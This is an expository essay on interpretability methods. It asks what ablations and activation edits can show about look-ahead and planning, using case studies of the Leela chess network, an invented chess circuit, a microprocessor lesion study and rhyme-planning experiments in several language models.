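In the most direct objection to the Leela study, a commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that ablations of this kind cannot distinguish look-ahead from stored patterns, even in principle. The commenter thought that Leela could have stored the knight sacrifice together with its exceptions, and that it would then need the same information about h4 as a network that follows the moves.

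Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two and guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. He argued that the ablations of attention heads point to mechanisms that many different positions share. He also strongly suspected, but had not shown, that Leela sometimes compares several lines of play.

The critic later tested Leela on composed chess problems, which differ from positions in ordinary games. On 1,895 problems with one winning move, Leela found the first move slightly more than half the time. It did no worse on longer mates than on shorter ones. A player who had seen a forced mate would be almost certain of winning, but Leela's estimated chance of winning was around 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their length, and 30% on those it missed.

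This is reasonable evidence that Leela often finds such moves without working out the mate, but weak evidence about the filtered puzzles. Jenner answered that the composed problems are probably so hard that Leela gets many first moves right by luck, whereas his team had discarded puzzles whose first move even a weak network would find. The critic accepted that Leela might occasionally look ahead, and Jenner found it plausible that only a small part of its strength comes from doing so.

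The critic is right that the ablations leave open what role stored patterns play. A separate question is whether the ablations caused only general damage. The controls in the Leela study make this less likely but do not rule it out. An experiment with comparison decisions could test for it without settling the dispute over stored patterns.

### The missing comparison experiment

Jenner remarked in the same discussion that the mechanisms are "much less prevalent in random states", but called this anecdotal. A proper test needs positions that closely resemble the sacrifices and have a predictable third move, but in which that move does not affect the choice of the first.

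Profitable exchanges would fit. Suppose a white rook captures a queen on g6, a pawn takes the rook, and White then makes an obvious move on another square. The landing squares follow the 112 pattern, as in the knight sacrifice, but capturing the queen is good whatever White does next. Lichess has published more than 7.4 billion games, according to Lin and colleagues, so researchers should be able to find enough such positions. The experiment could run as follows:

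1. Collect exchanges in which several kinds of weak network find the first move. Keep those in which Leela still chooses it after a small edit makes the third move impossible.
2. Pair each exchange with a sacrifice puzzle of the same pattern in which Leela gives the correct move about the same probability. Exchanges with a second attractive capture would help, because Leela is probably almost certain of the simplest ones.
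3. Cut the entry from the third-move square to the first-move square in L12H12. Repeat this with the entry's average weight and with its weight in a random position, and rescale the other weights so that they still add up to 1.
4. Cut other entries of similar weight that lead to the first-move square, in this head and in others from the same layer.
5. Calculate the selectivity statistic and compare the target with damage-matched ablations.
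6. Read out the earlier layers to check whether the solution disappeared or the final layer overrode it.

The possible explanations predict different results:

| What the target entry does | Target entry cut, sacrifices | Target entry cut, exchanges | Another entry of equal weight cut, sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a later move that the decision depends on | Large loss | Little loss | Little loss |
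| Supports any capture followed by a recapture | Large loss | Large loss | Little loss |
| Is important only because of its large weight | Large loss | Large loss | Large loss |

The piece-head ablation needs the same comparison, with puzzles and exchanges matched on the piece that makes the third move. Researchers should also report the 123 puzzles separately and compare them with exchanges that have three different landing squares, because L12H12 seems to matter little in those puzzles. If blocking the piece heads harmed performance on those puzzles but not on the matched exchanges, the evidence for look-ahead would extend beyond sacrifices.

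## What an ablation leaves unknown about a component's computation

If researchers ran the missing chess experiment and found that cutting the entry in L12H12 harms Leela's play on the sacrifices but not on the matched exchanges, they would have good evidence that Leela depends on this entry to find sacrifices. They would not have shown that the entry computes a future position. It can't, because an attention entry only sets how much information passes from one square to another. It is easier to confuse what the network depends on with what the component computes when the component is a whole head, a channel or a group of neurons.

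### From necessity to function

The inference has three steps:

1. Disabling component C lowers performance on look-ahead decisions by more than equally severe general damage would.
2. C is therefore necessary for that performance, under this ablation and on these inputs.
3. C therefore computes look-ahead.

Step 2 adds very little to step 1, but step 3 depends on a further premise, that any component a network needs for look-ahead also computes it. That premise is false. A loss shows that C's normal output was more useful to the network than the replacement value, but the normal output can be useful for many reasons:

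- C may supply an input, such as which squares the opponent guards now.
- It may carry a result from the place where the network computes it to the place where the network scores its moves.
- It may hold a memory of an earlier result, as the path channels in the Sokoban network do between moves.
- It may set a scale. If the network multiplies its evidence about later moves by C's output, setting C to zero erases that evidence, even if C's output is the same in every position.
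- It may suppress a rival answer. Leela's late layers favour safe moves, so disabling a component that counteracts this preference could make the network reject sacrifices it has worked out correctly.

### A radio and a microprocessor

The psychologist Richard Gregory used a radio to illustrate the problem in an interview for Web of Stories. A radio may howl when someone removes one of its parts, but that doesn't mean the part was there to suppress howling. Removing the part creates a different system, in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed. Similarly, a chess network might always choose safe moves after losing ten of its heads, even if the function of those heads was never to suppress safe moves.

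Even when an ablation identifies the right part, its computation can remain unknown. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a 2014 parable about brain research, describes a neuropsychologist with a hundred computers damaged by a hammer. She picks the few whose only problem is the display and finds that they all have damage to the video card. The card is necessary for the display, but she still can't explain how the computer produces a picture.

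In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the processor could still start three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for one or two of the games but not for all three.

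Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games, so a researcher might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". It would pass a test for selective loss, since removing it stops Donkey Kong and leaves the other games running. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as adders, and none is specialised for a game. A transistor probably matters for only one of the three games because only that game's program uses a certain operation, and a fourth game might use it too.

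They suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Comparison decisions serve a similar purpose in tests of look-ahead because they share most of their operations with the look-ahead decisions. But even a closely matched pair differs in several operations. To find the knight sacrifice, a network has to read the relevant squares, work out the later position, and pass the result to where it scores the knight's move. Removing a component that does any one of these steps could cause a selective loss.

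### Three components with the same loss

A small invented circuit makes this concrete. White can sacrifice the knight on g6 or play a safe move. The sacrifice works if no black piece guards h4, where the rook will give checkmate, and if the h-file will be open once a pawn has captured the knight. The circuit has three components:

- The guard detector outputs 1 if no black piece guards h4 now, and 0 otherwise.
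- The evaluator works out the position after the capture. It outputs 1 if the guard detector's output is 1 and the h-file will be open, and 0 otherwise.
- The carrier copies the evaluator's output to g6, where the network scores the knight's move.

The network then computes

log odds of the sacrifice = 4 × (carrier's output) − 2

When the sacrifice works, all three components output 1, the log odds are 2, and the sacrifice gets a probability of 88%. Setting any one of the components to zero also makes the carrier's output zero, so the log odds fall to −2 and the probability to 12%. Simple captures elsewhere on the board use none of the three components, so they are unaffected.

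The tests for selective loss therefore can't distinguish the components. Replacing their outputs with means would not help if the h-file opens in every test position, because all three would then always have the same output. Telling them apart requires a position where their outputs differ, such as one where h4 is unguarded but another pawn keeps the h-file closed.

| | Guard detector | Evaluator | Carrier |
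|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on sacrifices when set to 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Loss on simple captures when set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal output when the h-file stays closed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network's choice on that board when researchers set the output to 1 | Safe move | Sacrifice | Sacrifice |

The closed file distinguishes the guard detector from the other two. To tell the evaluator from the carrier, researchers can set each to 1 in turn on the same board and watch the other. Setting the evaluator to 1 raises the carrier to 1, but setting the carrier to 1 leaves the evaluator at 0. Researchers would also have to check that no earlier component already contains the answer, because the evaluator could be copying it.

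A better comparison decision would also have revealed the guard detector. One example is whether White's rook should take a pawn on h4, which depends on whether a black piece guards that square. Removing the guard detector would harm this decision, but removing the evaluator or the carrier would not.

### Redundancy and sufficiency

A component can also compute look-ahead without being necessary for it. Suppose the circuit has two identical evaluators, and the carrier copies whichever output is larger. Removing either evaluator changes nothing, but removing both causes a drop of 4.0. Researchers who remove one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither evaluator computes look-ahead. They can make the same mistake when later layers compensate for a loss. Testing every pair takes a lot of computation, since Leela's 360 heads form 64,620 pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous.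 Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as which heads carry the same information, to decide which to remove together.

Sufficiency needs its own test. A component is sufficient for a behaviour if changing its content alone produces the behaviour while the rest of the network works normally. Researchers can take the component's output from a position where the sacrifice works, insert it in a position where the sacrifice fails, and see whether the network now sacrifices. In the circuit with two evaluators, the results would be:

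| Component | Necessary | Sufficient | Evaluates a later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard detector | Yes | No | No |
| Either evaluator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carrier | Yes | Yes | No |

The carrier passes both tests and evaluates nothing, while the evaluators are the only components that single ablations would miss.

### Changing a planned rhyme

Researchers can get better evidence by changing the content of a supposed plan and predicting the new action. General damage can make a network fail, but is unlikely to make it carry out the particular alternative they chose. Rhyming couplets suit this kind of test because the first line limits how the second can end but leaves the words in between open.

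In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". They used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary model that represents a network's activations as a large set of features, each ideally standing for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. According to *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the model normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

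After the edit, the model still wrote a sensible line that rhymed, so the edit had not damaged its general ability to write verse. The words before the rhyme also changed, and they suit the new ending. These results are much more informative than an ordinary drop in performance would have been.

Suppressing a word does not fully specify what should replace it, though "habit" was the obvious candidate. Inserting a word allows a sharper prediction. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, reports that when the Anthropic team inserted features for a chosen word in 25 random poems, the line ended in that word 70% of the time. The team inserted one of the words, "green", whether or not it rhymed, so the model's normal rhyming ability can't explain the result. In a further test on the carrot couplet, the edit worked only at the newline. Jacopin also notes that the team found features for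 planned words in only about half of the poems and gave no figure for the strength of its edits, so readers can't tell how far the edits pushed the activations outside their normal range.

### Planning and improvisation in smaller models

Not every model rhymes this way. Given the same first line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues searched for features that point to a later word while the model is still writing earlier ones. They counted a feature as planning only if suppressing it changed the next word and at least one word in between, and removed the later word from the output. No feature in the couplet met these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when the model was about to write that word.

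The same model did sometimes plan by this definition when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python calls element 1. After naming the list, the model normally wrote a comma and then the instruction to sort by element 1. Suppressing an early feature for "1" made it close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the code lacked the instruction and failed its test.

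These conditions require the later word to disappear, but they don't predict what will replace it. General damage could meet them too, although Nainani and colleagues excluded nonsensical outputs. Another of their examples is more convincing. The model normally computed a tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid) with a direct formula. When they suppressed a feature for the "2" in that formula, the model instead computed each number from the previous one. The new code was wrong, but it used a recognisable alternative method rather than a broken version of the formula.

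### Editing the first line or editing a plan

Maar and colleagues tested rhyming in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one sound, such as "-ing", and over lines ending in another, such as "-ight". They added 1.5 times the difference to the activation at a single position and let the model write the second line. Editing the activation at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, and most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. In one model, the edit changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

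This edit may have changed how the model represents the input, rather than a plan. The first line of that couplet ends in "wing". If the model now represents "wing" as a word ending in "-ight", it will rhyme with "-ight" even if it chooses the rhyme at the last moment. The equivalent in the chess circuit would be editing the guard detector. The newline is a better place to test for a plan because it comes after the rhyme word and before the second line. Maar and colleagues found that only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B showed a pronounced effect at the newline.

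*Where's the Plan?* compared what probes can read at the newline with what the model uses there, in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each of three families, probes predicted this word clearly better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. This advantage generally grew with model size, and in Gemma-3 it appeared even at 1 billion parameters.

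The researchers then replaced the activations at one position with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". They did this at every layer at once and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word.

| Model | Edit at the last word of the first line | Edit at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
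| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the ten other models exceeded 7% at the newline. Several models therefore had information about the rhyme there, but only Gemma-3-27B used it, out of these 14. Editing a single layer of that model produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%). The interval is wide because the researchers used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

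Replacing the last word's activation with zeros, or with one from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the target rhyme. Disrupting the model was therefore not enough to produce it. Being able to rule out general disruption as the cause is the main advantage of predicting a particular new output.

### Five heads that had no effect one at a time

Only attention heads can bring information about the rhyme from the last word to the newline. *Where's the Plan?* edited the heads in layers 27 to 45 of Gemma-3-27B one at a time, and none had a measurable effect. The researchers then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the newline to the last word. Editing the top one, two or three together still had almost no effect, but editing the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. Most likely, when fewer heads were edited, the others still supplied the original rhyme.

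In a stricter version, the five heads received only the difference in rhyme word between the two prompts. The new rhyme then appeared 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of editing the whole activation at the best layer. Random sets of heads never produced it. This is good evidence that the five heads are nearly sufficient to pass on the rhyme, but it doesn't show that the model needs them, because the researchers changed what the heads carried and did not remove them.

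The heads also seem closer to the carrier than to the evaluator, since they pass on information about a word already in the prompt. Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 9B, where two heads bring information from the end of the first line into the second. In four couplets, giving these two heads the values they had under the edit recovered 59% to 93% of its effect on the choice between the old and new continuations. In one of the four, the old continuation was still more likely than the new one. The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the output only towards the end of the second line.

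### Do the earlier words prepare the new ending?

A model that stores a rhyme and uses it only to choose the last word isn't looking ahead, because the rhyme doesn't influence any earlier choice. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* therefore distinguishes forward planning, in which a representation causes the model to write a later word, from backward planning, in which the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that later word.

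The study tested both in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of a couplet's first line, the researchers reversed and amplified the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest normally rhymes about 60% of the time. The words in the middle of the second line changed too.

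To test whether the changed words helped produce the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the new one, then let the model finish each with the edit still in place. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so the changed words had not helped. A change in the intermediate words is therefore weak evidence of backward planning unless the new words also make the new ending more likely.

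Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in that word without any edit. All 23 models recovered the intended rhyme from normally written lines more often than chance, and the new rhyme from edited lines about as often. Only the remaining words of the second line could supply the rhyme in this test, whereas in the Qwen3 test the edit could supply it whatever the words were, which may have hidden a small contribution from them. The two results are compatible if models prepare their rhymes slightly.

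The clearest case of backward planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* covers only two words. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Some features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model normally got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it got wrong, while multiplying random features did not help. The edits hardly affected cases where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is more common and the model produces it by default.

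### Could the edits work through a shortcut?

An edit can produce the predicted action without changing a plan. For example, the "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly because the two words often occur together. The researchers checked this by strengthening the features again while holding all other features at their normal values, which left only their direct effect. This effect was much weaker and lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

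In another experiment, an intervention appeared to work because of a shortcut. Jacopin had three small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, write the last line of a four-line poem. Jacopin strengthened features for a chosen word at the newline just before that line. If the newline held a plan for the rhyme, the line should have ended in the chosen word or one that rhymes with it. Instead, Gemma 2 2B put the word at the start of the line in 703 of 720 cases. With "around", it wrote "Around the town, she went about", which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

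The number of lines that ended in the target rhyme rose from 21 to 38 of 720 (p = 0.03), but some of these lines only repeated the inserted word at the end. Among lines that did not contain the inserted word, the number with the target rhyme fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose these stricter counts after seeing the data, but the first count is clearly unsuitable because repeating the inserted word is enough to raise it.

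The way researchers choose features can also favour shortcuts. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote in the output, which may have missed features that represent a plan in some other form. Editing the selected features did change the rhyme at the position immediately before the rhyme word, but the features were inactive there, so the edits introduced a signal that the models were not using at that point.

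Activation patching avoids both problems because it requires no choice of features or strength. Jacopin used it in Gemma 2 2B with pairs of poems that were identical up to the newline except for the last word of the third line. Replacing the activations at the newline with those from the paired poem changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement (p = 0.12). The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The paired activations differed, so the newline contained some information about the rhyme word, but the model made little or no use of it for the rhyme.

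Even a natural activation can have an effect when inserted that it does not have in normal operation. *Where's the Plan?* acknowledges that the information at the newline might influence Gemma-3-27B only when researchers insert it. In an unedited run, the rhyme word and the newline agree, so the model could rely on either. To help find out which, researchers could ablate the newline by replacing its activation with its average over many rhymes, then check whether the model still rhymes. If it stopped rhyming but still wrote sensible lines, then it normally depends on the newline. If it kept rhyming, the newline could be redundant or unused.

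The objection is strongest when researchers make large artificial edits or edit activations just before the output. It is weaker against the result for Gemma-3-27B, where the inserted activations were natural, the rhyme came about eight tokens later on average, and random heads had no effect. A shortcut would have to carry the right rhyme sound across most of a line. That would amount to storing the rhyme, but it would not show that the model wrote the rest of the line to fit it.

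### From general harm to an account of the computation

Huang ranks causal claims from correlation, through decodability, an intervention effect and a specific causal contribution, to a mechanistic role. By this ranking, the five copying heads in GPT-2 small reached only the intervention effect, and Huang does not claim that they compute the copying. A similar order for look-ahead, from weakest to strongest, is:

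| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Disabling the components harms performance. | A loss on look-ahead decisions with several replacement values |
| 2. The components are unusually important for these decisions. | A larger loss than from matched random ablations, on cases not used to choose the components |
| 3. The loss is selective. | A larger loss on look-ahead decisions than from damage-matched ablations |
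| 4. The components carry information about a later step, and the network uses it. | An edit to that information produces the later action that researchers predicted, and control edits of similar size do not |
| 5. The network uses this information to choose an earlier action. | The edit changes the earlier action to one that prepares the new later action, and a direct effect on the output does not explain the change |
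| 6. The components compute the later step. | Researchers know what the components read, can predict their output in new cases, and find no earlier component that already contains the answer |

Evidence for a stronger claim doesn't always require evidence for the weaker ones. If two components are redundant, an edit to both may support claim 4 even though disabling either one alone does no harm. Researchers who start with single ablations and stop when they find no harm would never try that edit.

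The five heads in Gemma-3-27B support claim 4, and the "accountant" features support claim 5. The Sokoban network comes closest to supporting claim 6, because researchers traced the weights that extend a plan from square to square and changed the plan by editing those weights. For "accountant", claim 6 would also require an explanation of how the model gets from "handles financial records" to the word, which the edits to the article do not provide.
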